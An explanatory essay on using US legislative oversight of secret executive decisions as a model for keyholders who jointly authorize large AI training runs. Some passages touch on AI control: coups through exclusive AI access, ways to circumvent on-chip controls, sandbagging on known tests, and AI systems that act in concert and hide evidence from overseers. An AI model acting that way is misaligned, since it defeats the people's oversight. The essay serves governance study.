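# Legislative Oversight of Secret Executive Decisions as a Model for Authorizing AI Compute

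## Secret decisions, elected overseers and AI keyholders

Legislative oversight is the monitoring by elected representatives of how the executive branch uses the powers and money they have given it. Most oversight is public, but a small part concerns secret government decisions, such as covert action (operations to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role) and some kinds of surveillance. For that part, democracies rely on a few legislators who meet in private, helped by cleared staff, whose security clearances let them read classified material on members' behalf.

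More recently, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggested that several parties might jointly control whether the largest AI computing jobs can start. These parties, here called keyholders, would also have secrets to keep, because they would make some decisions on evidence too dangerous to publish. They would need oversight, and the legislators' arrangement is an obvious candidate.

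Voters hold a government to account by judging what it did, but they cannot judge a decision they never hear of. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson (2003) starts from James Madison, who thought elections the chief safeguard against abuse but wanted "auxiliary precautions" inside the government too. When decisions are secret, voters rely almost entirely on those precautions. Overseers judge the decisions on the voters' behalf, and voters have little means of checking how well they do it. In 1977 the Senate's intelligence committee set itself the standard that "even secret activities must be as accountable to the public as possible" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in *Intelligence Oversight Steps Back from Public Accountability*), and people have argued since then over how much accountability is possible.

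### Classification, clearance and need to know

The US government protects secrets of this sort as classified information, under a uniform system set out in *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009). An official with classification authority may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it belongs to one of eight categories, and the official can identify or describe the harm that disclosure would do to national security. The categories include cryptology, scientific and technological matters, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure would cause damage, Secret if it would cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". The order also forbids officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

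To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance (an agency head's finding that the person is eligible for access), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know" that particular information. Because of the last condition, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to read about satellites. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials may create special access programs, which further limit the number of readers.

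The executive branch sets much of classification policy itself, so it has a large say in what its overseers may see. *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists this practice among the things Congress might want to examine. Under Obama's rules, if an official can't name an earlier release date, information stays secret for ten years, or up to twenty-five if it is more sensitive. A voter who learns in 2036 that officials approved a dangerous AI project in 2026 can do very little about it.

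### How Congress came to have intelligence committees

For almost three decades after the CIA's founding in 1947, Congress mostly preferred not to scrutinize the agency. According to Johnson, when the CIA's director tried in 1973 to give Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer, a full account of operations abroad, Stennis cut him off, saying, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

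Late in 1974, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied inside the United States. On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an eleven-member inquiry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Senator Frank Church led it, and Representative Otis Pike led a parallel inquiry in the House. Investigators that year uncovered assassination plots against foreign leaders, illegal mail openings and wiretaps, intelligence files on more than a million Americans, and an FBI program of smear campaigns against people whose views the bureau disliked. The Church Committee's final report ran to 2,702 pages, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). Church blamed much of the abuse on the agencies' immunity from congressional oversight. In a statement recorded by the Congressional Research Service in 1976, he asked for a strong committee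 with full access to information and power over authorization.

Both inquiries recommended permanent intelligence committees, as the House Intelligence Committee's *The Church and Pike Investigation Committees* (2004) notes. The Senate created its committee on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22, and gave it authority over the agencies' legislation and budgets. Kaiser (1978) called this authority unprecedented in *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. The House created its committee in 1977. These two committees are the model for everything proposed below.

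### The keyholder idea

Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialized chips working together. Sastry and colleagues proposed dividing control of the "start switch" among several parties, so that the chips begin only when every party has approved the workload with a digital signature. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that several authorized people must open together. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described the same scheme as "akin to distributing a veto".

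Part of the motive for splitting the keys to AI hardware is fear that a very small group could seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that senior officials in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman capabilities and build up enough power to stage a coup. They recommend sharing frontier systems among several stakeholders and increasing oversight of the projects. Splitting the keys is one way to make exclusive access harder.

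If approval must be unanimous, though, one lost key or one stubborn party can stop every job. A threshold rule tolerates some lost keys and refusals because a job needs valid signatures from any *k* of *n* keyholders, such as any three of five.

1. The developer describes the job: the program, the amount of computing, the safeguards. Software reduces the description to a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the description.
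2. Each keyholder who approves signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has.
3. A "guarantee processor", a trusted component sealed in with the AI chip, stores the five matching public keys. It discards signatures from anyone off the list, counts no keyholder twice, and tests each remaining signature against its public key.
4. At three valid signatures, the job runs. At two, the chips stay idle.

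Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *k* keyholders can approve a job and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. With 3 of 5, ten trios can approve a job, and three refusals block it. Two keyholders who fall ill, lose their keys or take bribes cannot settle the outcome by themselves. A 5-of-5 rule would give every keyholder a veto, while a 1-of-5 rule would let any of them start the job alone.

A 3-of-5 rule for training runs combines ideas from two papers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives pseudocode for the counting procedure, which it uses to authorize updates to the rules stored on a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips might perform certain training runs only after one or more authorities have signed that specific run. It also considers licenses that all or a majority of a set of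 governments must sign.

Whoever controls a chip's updates has more power than any keyholder, because an update can change who the signers are and how many must agree. Stopping a job is harder than starting one because the chip's owner can block an incoming "stop" message. Petrie and colleagues therefore hold that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block halts essential operations when it lacks an up-to-date authorization. If permissions last three months, an operator can carry on for up to three months after the keyholders change their minds.

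Sastry and colleagues (2024) noted that joint control makes it harder for anyone to act alone but may also give enormous power to every party with a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes, for example, a state that secretly finds a way around the controls and then withholds its signature from any change to the rules, leaving everyone else bound.

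### What exists and what is only a proposal

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty controls by how close engineers are to being able to use them. The controls most similar to the keyholder idea were rated furthest from being usable.

| Control | What it does | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access control | The provider suspends or limits a customer | Currently deployable |
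| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centers and factories | Currently deployable |
| Chip location checks | Signal delays show roughly where a chip is | Near-term, in software form |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Requires research and development |
| Hardware off-switch | The chip stops without a current license | Requires research and development |
| Multiparty approval of training runs | The job waits for several signatures | Speculative |

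Ansari found no prototype of multiparty approval. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory fails to answer, or who chooses the signatories. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a less ambitious goal, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips.

A weaker version could arrive sooner, because cloud companies already run software that enforces rules across a data center. A company could program it to hold a job until it received three signatures. But the company could still start the job without them, so a 3-of-5 rule in software amounts to a promise by the operator and needs inspectors or courts to enforce it.

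Congress is debating a simpler matter, which is how to track where chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of revealing illegal diversion, and legislators were still negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill in mid-November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Even on this comparatively easy question, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, was depending on what a company chose to tell him privately. He says that Nvidia representatives told him the chipmaker could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing, according to *Nvidia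 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### What keyholders would have to keep secret

Sastry and colleagues noted that keyholders with a vote or veto over a training run would need to know its relevant features, some of them sensitive, and that developers would have to limit carefully what they share. They hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, might one day reduce how much sensitive information developers have to disclose.

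Much of the sensitive material would be ordinary trade secrets. Hazardous AI information, meaning facts about AI systems or their outputs that could help someone cause serious harm, is harder to handle. A test might show that a model gives working help with a biological weapon, and the transcript would then be a set of instructions. A model might find an unpatched flaw in widely used software. Keyholders would also want to know how a developer guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that information would be useful to a thief. The test questions need protection too, because a developer who knows them can train a model to underperform on them.

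Explaining a decision can disclose as much as releasing the evidence behind it. If three keyholders refuse a run and announce that an earlier version broke into a certain kind of power-plant controller, they tell attackers where to look. The US government has already faced a version of this problem. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the threshold that makes an AI model a "covered frontier model" is classified. Obama's classification categories would cover many of these facts, but only where the government owns, produces or controls the information, and AI companies produce much of it themselves.

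### Being told, being asked and looking back

Calls for "oversight" of AI often don't specify whether legislators would be notified of a secret decision, have to consent to it, or review it afterward. Under a notification rule, legislators must be told of a decision but have no legal power to block it. US law on covert action relies on notification and lets the president confine notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders, the Gang of Eight. A consent rule is stronger because the decision has no legal effect until legislators, or a body they appoint, approve it. In review after the fact, legislators examine the record and can expose the decision, penalize those responsible or change the law, but they cannot undo a training run that has finished.

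Giving the legislature's appointee one of the five keys would not make the legislature's consent necessary. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, any three of the other four keyholders could act without the appointee. To require consent, the rule would have to be "any three, including the legislature's".

Whatever their legal powers, overseers must first find out that something is wrong. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) contrasted two ways Congress can do this. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain, and it responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz found fire-alarm oversight more prominent in Congress, and they argued that a legislature that does little direct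 monitoring may still be in control. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, identified a weakness of fire-alarm oversight, which is that those who raise the alarm are, by definition, groups that the agency's decisions affect.

Secrecy disables most of the alarms, since people cannot complain about what they do not know. In 1974, a newspaper had to raise the alarm. Secrecy also weakens patrols, because legislators get little credit for them. The Cato Institute's *Why Intelligence Community Needs GAO Oversight* notes that a member who fixes a problem in a secret program cannot issue a press release about it, and that intense scrutiny tends to come in bursts after a major failure.

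Complaints about keyholders would also come mostly from one side. A developer would know when keyholders refused its run and could protest loudly, but the people put at risk by a wrongly approved run would not hear about it. Oversight that relied only on complaints would therefore push keyholders toward approving runs, and only someone who routinely read a sample of the approvals could counter that pressure.

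There are four main positions on who that someone should be and what powers they should have. Supporters of notification would tell a few cleared legislators about each decision and let them object by political means. Supporters of consent would not let a job start until legislators or their appointees approved it. A third group would leave the decision to the executive or to technical experts, who can act faster and understand more of what they read. A fourth distrusts secret oversight no matter who conducts it and would make as much as possible public.

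## The case for notifying a few cleared legislators

Supporters of notification can point to the procedure the US already uses for covert actions. Before an agency starts one, the president must sign a document justifying it, and at least a few legislators must normally be told. Congress and successive presidents have argued over the details since 1974. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, wants Congress to copy the procedure for the government's riskiest uses of AI.

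### From the president's signature to the committees

The covert action statute (50 U.S.C. § 3093, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*) bars the president from authorizing a covert action without first determining that it is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The president records this determination in a finding. Under section 3094, no agency may spend money on the operation until a finding exists.

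A finding must name each agency that will play a significant part. It must also disclose any plan to have outsiders, such as a foreign government, pay for the operation or carry it out. It may not authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute, or anything that has already happened. If there is no time to write a finding, the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision immediately and the written finding must follow within 48 hours.

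The president then reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, as soon as possible and before the operation begins. From then on, the agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and must hand over any material the committees request. Rosenbach and Peritz, in a 2009 memo for Harvard's Belfer Center, trace that phrase to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which governed a dangerous technology. But the agencies need only comply as far as "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" allows.

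The president may report the finding to the Gang of Eight alone in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". Suppose a president does this on March 1 and gives written reasons the same day. The other members of the two committees receive only notice of the finding and a general description of it. By August 28, 180 days later, the president must either show all of them the finding or send the eight leaders a new statement of why the others still cannot see it. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the statute does not limit the number of renewals.

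Operations can also go beyond their original findings, so the president must report any significant change or new undertaking in the same way. In judging significance, the president must weigh several factors, including the risk of deaths, the cost, and the damage to diplomatic relations if the activity became public.

Legislators have no veto at any stage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in 1980 clarifying that Congress does not approve the start of any particular covert action. Legislators can object in private, and they can cut off money later because the CIA usually pays for a new operation from a contingency fund that Congress refills each year.

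### What each amendment repaired

In 1974, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment gave Congress its first formal right to hear about the CIA's covert operations. According to Rosenbach and Peritz, the Watergate scandal was a major cause. But the amendment required the CIA to report to as many as eight committees, which gave presidents a legitimate reason to worry about leaks.

That worry shaped the events of 1980, when President Jimmy Carter sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling any of the committees beforehand. The mission failed. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* recounts how two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee reacted. Birch Bayh, the chairman, was reportedly furious, while a senior Republican sided with Carter: "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life." Bayh suggested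 that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

Later that year, Congress cut the number of committees to two and created the Gang of Eight. This exception began partly as a remedy for telling Congress nothing, though critics now attack it as a way of hiding things from Congress. Its sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees should hear more, under procedures that the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found that the committees' rules do not appear to contain any such procedures. Members of Congress told the Service that whatever procedures exist came from the executive branch.

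Congress also tried informal agreements, such as the Casey Accords, which the Senate committee signed with CIA director William Casey. A 1986 addendum provided for notice before the United States first supplied significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. Months earlier, President Ronald Reagan had signed a finding authorizing secret missile transfers to Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), and the committees did not yet know about it.

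After those transfers came to light in the Iran-Contra affair, Congress enacted the present section in 1991. That law introduced the requirement of a written finding, the ban on approving past operations and the rules on outside participants. It also covered every government agency, so a president cannot escape the rules by giving the CIA's work to another agency. The legislators who negotiated the final text said that presidents should use the Gang of Eight only for operations of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", but they left those words out of the statute.

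By 2009, the House committee wanted the committees, instead of the president, to decide when to limit notice. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress passed the Senate's milder version in 2010. Before then, a president could give the reasons for limited notice orally and never revisit them. The 2010 law required written reasons and the 180-day review, and it gave the remaining committee members a right to the general description. Agencies also had to explain an operation's legal basis on request, and the president had to record which legislators were told of each finding and when. That record should make it harder for either side to misremember a briefing. In 2014 Congress added a requirement to plan for leaks.

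### How late is "timely"?

Sometimes a president tells nobody in Congress beforehand, not even the eight leaders known as the Gang of Eight. The statute allows this but requires the president to "fully inform" both intelligence committees afterward "in a timely fashion" and to explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president who skips the Gang of Eight therefore can't limit the later notice to them. This gives presidents a modest reason to tell the eight leaders on time.

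Congress and the executive branch have never agreed on what "timely" means. In the Senate debate on the 1980 law, the bill's supporters did not settle the underlying constitutional question, "specifically reserving both of our positions", in a passage the White House (1989) later quoted. In 1986, after Reagan had kept the Iran initiative from Congress for months, the attorney general asked government lawyers whether this was legal.

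*The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)*, a 1986 Justice Department opinion, concludes that the president had complied. It reasons that the Constitution gives the president broad authority to conduct foreign relations, and that a vague statute must leave room for that authority. A president may therefore wait to notify Congress until disclosure no longer threatens the operation's success. Since disclosure halfway through can ruin an operation as easily as disclosure beforehand, the wait may last until the operation is nearly over. The opinion at one point describes the president's choice of when to notify as "virtually unfettered". It also acknowledges that it was written under "urgent time pressures" and does not analyze all the arguments on both sides.

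On that reading, the longer an operation needs to stay secret, the longer Congress doesn't know about it, so notice stops working as a check on the operations that have the most time to go wrong.

Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, partly retreated from this position. Rostow (1989), in *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*, circulated a draft letter in which William Barr of the Justice Department wrote that delays beyond 48 hours would be rare, for example when disclosure could endanger American lives, and that officials would reconsider each delay at least every ten days. In October 1989 Bush promised to notify the committees "within a few days" and said he would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay.

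The legislators who negotiated the 1991 law interpreted "timely" as "within a few days", but admitted that no statute could stop a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer. Robert Gates, then Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a delay lasted more than a few days. The statute still doesn't specify a number of days, though Rosenbach and Peritz report that Congress generally takes "timely" to mean two.

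### Briefings by custom and notice after the fact

For secret activities other than covert action, such as collecting intelligence, the executive branch often briefs an even smaller group called the Gang of Four, made up of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. These briefings have no basis in statute or in either committee's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) describes them as oral, with no written record and no note-taking.

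The custom of notifying only a few legislators is older than the committees, and the committees' leaders have mostly gone along with it. Although Bayh was angry about the hostage rescue, he recalled that on other matters the president "let me know but not the entire committee", and that he had been content to keep it that way. Defenders of these briefings cite the law's "due regard" language. Some critics think the briefings are unlawful because no statute provides for them.

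No statute appears to forbid the leaders from telling their committee colleagues what they heard. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* describes the supposed ban as more a convention than a binding requirement. But conventions can still bind in practice. Silvestre Reyes, a former House committee chairman, said that under President George W. Bush he could not bring a lawyer or subject expert to restricted briefings. Bush's officials gave their first briefings on warrantless surveillance to the Gang of Four.

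Military cyber operations follow a different rule, in title 10 of the U.S. Code. The secretary of defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours *after* a sensitive operation. An attack or defensive action counts as sensitive if it targets a country or foreign terrorist group with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities, and if it has a medium or high chance of political retaliation or unwanted detection, or medium or high collateral effects. The secretary may add other cases. The rule exempts covert actions, because section 3093 already covers them, and exercises held with the consent of the countries affected.

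| Secret activity | Who hears of it | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, normal case | Both intelligence committees | Before it begins | Statute |
| Covert action, extraordinary circumstances | Gang of Eight, with a general description to other committee members | Before it begins | Statute |
| Covert action without prior notice | Both intelligence committees in full | Afterward, "in a timely fashion" | Statute |
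| Especially sensitive intelligence collection | Gang of Four, orally | No fixed time | Custom |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defense committees, in writing | Within 48 hours afterward | Statute |

The cyber rule is in some ways the better template for AI, because it depends on predicted risk and has a deadline that anyone can check. Its weakness is that the department running the operation also estimates the risk, and a low estimate can remove the duty to report. The drafters partly addressed this by also covering operations that turn out to have medium or high collateral effects, whatever the planners expected, which is possible only when notice comes after the event.

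The rule still leaves gaps. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that it does not change oversight of certain preparatory cyber operations, which forces carry out before conventional fighting starts. A separate provision of the U.S. Code gives the defense committees a quarterly briefing that includes clandestine military activity in cyberspace, but three months is a long time in a cyber conflict. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar worry in Congress that commanders label too many military operations, not only cyber ones, as preparation and so keep them from the intelligence committees.

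### Deeks's "AI Determination"

In 2023 most AI bills in Congress dealt with consumers or with ordinary government services. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, argued that AI in the hands of soldiers and spies could be just as dangerous, since a badly designed system might derail foreign policy or provoke another state to retaliate. Deeks proposed a statute covering tools that could do any of the following:

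- start an armed conflict, or use nuclear weapons, without a human decision
- use physical force without a human decision
- lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people
- create dangerous international tensions if an adversary discovered them

The general test would be a significant risk of loss of life, or a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic or military relations if the tool's existence or use leaked. Deeks's wording closely follows the covert action statute's list of what makes an undertaking significant.

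Under Deeks's proposal, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" before anyone used such a tool. It would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would also have to determine that using the tool was necessary to promote national security, assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law, and conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks. Current law does not require a covert action finding to weigh benefits against risks.

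Deeks would give the president a short time after signing to notify "certain congressional committees", whereas a covert action finding must normally reach the committees before the operation begins. Agencies would then have to keep the committees fully and currently informed, including about significant failures and changes in a tool's use. An AI statute that copied the notification language without setting a specific time limit would invite another long argument about the meaning of "timely".

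Deeks also suggested barring high-risk uses of AI that are intended, or highly likely, to influence American politics or public opinion. The covert action statute forbids only intentional influence. The broader wording would cover, for example, a deepfake made for a foreign audience but likely to fool Americans too.

If presidential approval proved too slow or burdensome, cabinet members could sign the determinations for their own agencies' tools and send them to the committees that oversee those agencies. This would probably produce more determinations. But a defense secretary has a stake in the department's own projects, and the president would no longer have to answer personally for each determination. Deeks also thought the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies might need separate statutes, because they have different missions and answer to different committees.

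### The double black box

Deeks developed these ideas in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, as a podcast episode of the same name explains (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). The inner box is the AI system, whose workings even its programmers may not understand. A committee that gains access to classified information may therefore still find that officials cannot tell it why the system recommended a particular target.

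This makes familiar oversight problems worse. Deeks expects government lawyers to struggle to trace the data on which contractors trained an algorithm, according to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of the book. Legislators may not know whether an intelligence report relied on AI or how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

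A notice requirement addresses only the outer box, government secrecy. Deeks would address the inner box, the opacity of AI itself, with expertise. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay on the book, Deeks suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff, which could serve as an in-house think tank for Congress. The book also calls for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and for reporting duties like those for covert action and risky cyber operations.

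Patel thinks reporting would improve on current practice but doubts the model transfers easily. Notice rules are written for separate, identifiable actions, such as a single operation or troop deployment. A battlefield AI system may produce a constant stream of recommendations, and Congress would have to decide which of them should require a notice. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the underlying data if they got it.

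In a lecture reported by Handrinos (2026) in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Deeks still favored presidential approval for high-risk uses, partly because people agree on procedures more easily than on substantive limits. Deeks said Congress had taken small steps so far and would probably keep doing so unless a major crisis forced it to do more.

### Why tell people who cannot say no?

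Supporters of a rule that lets legislators know but not decide argue that much of the benefit comes before any legislator reads the notice. A president who has to sign a finding can't later blame a subordinate for an operation that got out of hand, and so has a reason to ask hard questions first. Deeks expects an AI Determination to have the same effect.

The need for a signature also prompts legal review. Various administrations have had a group of lawyers from several agencies review draft findings, and Deeks thinks an AI statute would likely prompt a similar process. These lawyers work for the executive branch, so they are hardly independent, but they read the whole draft while it can still be changed, which most outside overseers don't get to do.

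Notifying legislators also exposes a plan to people who did not help make it. Deeks argues in the essay on the book that secrecy encourages groupthink, and that people with other missions and ambitions can counter it. Officials who must describe a plan to a skeptical senator may notice that it sounds foolish. Occasionally legislators change officials' minds. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House committee, said that he had once complained to Bush about a policy and got it changed. Hoekstra was describing his own influence, however, and secrecy makes his account hard to check.

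Notification is also fast, because nobody has to wait for an answer. Speed matters a great deal if an AI system must respond to a cyberattack within seconds, but much less for a large training run, which takes months to plan and carry out.

Evidence that informed legislators restrain presidents is mixed. Smith (2019), in *Secret but Constrained*, found that Cold War presidents were significantly less likely to start a CIA operation when the opposing party controlled Congress. After the 1975 oversight reforms gave the minority party better information, this restraint differed less between periods of divided and unified government. That is encouraging for notification, provided both parties receive the notices.

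Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, argue that congressional attention did more than formal rules to make presidents less willing to try to overthrow foreign governments covertly. They measured attention by how often legislators talked about intelligence and covert action on the floor of Congress. Two data sets show such attempts falling sharply before the reforms of the mid-1970s and rising again in the 1980s, when many of the formal rules were still in force. Floor speeches are public, however, so a legislator who learns of an operation in confidence and keeps quiet adds nothing to the attention they measured.

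### Oversight and success abroad

Presidents who resist notification often argue that oversight makes a country weaker. In *A Boom with Review*, the political scientist Michael Colaresi (2012) tested a version of this claim across many democracies. He collected data on press freedom, legislative oversight powers, and freedom of information laws that cover national security, then examined whether democracies with these institutions did better in international disputes.

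Colaresi used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from the results of contests between pairs. If country A has strength *a* and country B has strength *b*, the model gives A a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*) of winning. With strengths of 3 and 2, for example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning. The researcher lets strength depend on a country's characteristics and looks for the values that best fit the record of wins and losses.

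Democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win disputes than those without it, and they inflicted more casualties on their enemies. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) reports that a 2014 book by Colaresi found that these democracies also had higher military spending, more support for military action and more success in crises. Colaresi's explanation is that citizens will tolerate secrecy today if they expect to learn the truth later.

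These results weaken the claim that a threatened country must do without oversight. They are weaker evidence for notifying only the Gang of Eight, because Colaresi's measure combines legislative powers with a free press and information laws, and the theory depends on eventual disclosure to the public, which notifying eight legislators does not guarantee. Well-governed countries may also win disputes for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Winning disputes and killing more enemy soldiers are poor measures of whether overseers caught abuses.

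Others have questioned parts of this explanation. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* notes that nobody had shown that democracies with stronger oversight keep secrets better, and set out to examine the question using cases in which democracies mobilized troops privately. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, observes that such committees mostly watch the surveillance of their own citizens and rarely deal with foreign policy. Nedal and Schramm report that Colaresi also has doubts about deterrence, believing that even strong institutions may fail to prevent abuses because executives learn how to avoid exposure.

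### When the signer holds a key

If Congress applied the same procedure to AI compute, the person signing might be one of several keyholders who approve training runs. The constitutional dispute over timing would then largely disappear, because the Justice Department's case for delay rests on the president's own authority over foreign affairs, and a keyholder created by statute would have only the powers that the statute granted. Congress could require notice before every run starts, without exception. The dispute would return if the president, or an official who takes the president's orders, held a key, especially for a military or intelligence project.

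Patel's objection is also somewhat weaker for a training run, which has a beginning, a description and a set of signatures. That makes it much more like a covert operation than a battlefield system that never switches off. If the developer later wanted more computing power or weaker safeguards, the duty to report significant changes would apply almost as written. Patel's objection would still apply to notices about how people *use* a trained model.

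Personal responsibility, however, gets weaker. A president answers to voters and can be impeached, while a keyholder may be an engineer or a professor whom few people have heard of. Sharing the decision weakens responsibility further. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a single signer could have stopped the run by refusing only if exactly three keyholders signed. If four or five signed, each can truthfully say afterward that their refusal alone would not have stopped it.

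It would help if each keyholder wrote a separate determination. Following Deeks's outline, it could describe the run, confirm that it is lawful and explain why the benefits outweigh the risks. Each keyholder could sign a hash of those reasons and the job description, so that nobody could rewrite the reasons without detection after an accident. Keyholders from outside government would also need their own cleared lawyers, since they would lack an equivalent of the agencies' review group.

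Notices should cover refusals too. The covert action statute covers only approvals, because a president who rejects an operation does no obvious harm to anyone in Washington. But a keyholder who blocks a company's training run might be protecting the public or doing a competitor a favor, and legislators could not tell which without seeing the reasons.

Chips could enforce the duty to notify, which no statute can do to a president. The hardware might hold a job until the committee's computer sent back a signed receipt for the notice. The receipt would have to be automatic, because legislators would gain a veto if a committee chair could withhold it or a staff member could block it by unplugging the machine.

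## The case for requiring legislative consent in advance

Under Deeks's proposal, a president could use a dangerous AI system even if every legislator who heard about it objected. Supporters of advance consent would require the president to get legislators' approval first. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, has worked out how Congress might do this for the government's own AI. Germany already has a small body that approves surveillance in secret, but the US Constitution makes it hard to set up a similar body in the United States.

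### A ban with exceptions

In the spring of 2026, the AI company Anthropic was in court with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk, and people were debating which military and intelligence uses of AI the law should prohibit. O'Keefe (2026) argued in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress could not settle this question with rules alone. Whether a system is safe depends on many design choices that nobody can fully list in advance, so judging a particular system is easier than writing rules for all of them.

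Congress would start by naming "Protected Use Cases", areas of government work where AI could threaten the constitutional order and where remedies after the fact are weak. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic use of troops. A statute would ban AI in these areas by default, much as the Posse Comitatus Act keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

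Congress would approve two exceptions from the start. Agencies could use narrow AI, which O'Keefe thinks is unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilizing scale. They could also develop and test any system, since otherwise they would have nothing specific to show Congress. O'Keefe proposes funding this testing generously, partly so that vendors would take part despite the risk of rejection.

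For anything else, the president would have to send Congress a detailed request. The request would describe the system, its models and its safeguards, and report the test results. It would also state who could operate the system, for what purposes, what changes they could make and how overseers could monitor them. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would approve the deployment, with any amendments, by passing an ordinary law. The ban would stay in force for every other system.

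Because each approval would be a statute, Congress could attach almost any condition. A law might let prosecutors use a system in three districts for two years, permit security patches, forbid new uses, and cancel the permission if the prosecutors missed a required report.

### The officials a president now depends on

O'Keefe wants more than notice because presidents now govern through people who can refuse. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, must obey the law, and lack many of the legal protections a president has. An AI system built for obedience would not be restrained by fear of prison or by conscience. One system might also do the work of a whole department, so a single design decision could remove thousands of potential objectors.

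O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, security-camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably uncover thousands of crimes. An administration could secretly use it against opponents while sparing allies, and each case might look sound to a judge who saw only that case. Defendants find it very hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out. Today, such a scheme would need the cooperation of many agents and prosecutors, any of whom might refuse.

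Legislators would learn from a notice that the system existed, but notifying them would not bring back the people who might have refused to go along. O'Keefe also warns that AI systems could act together at superhuman speed and hide the evidence, so a committee reviewing their work afterward might be too late or find nothing.

Resistance by human officials can fail badly as a check, since officials carried out all the abuses that the Church Committee uncovered in 1975. O'Keefe's argument requires only that some officials sometimes resist. The argument would be weaker if Congress could make government AI refuse illegal orders, which O'Keefe has also proposed. O'Keefe replies that the law always has gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them.

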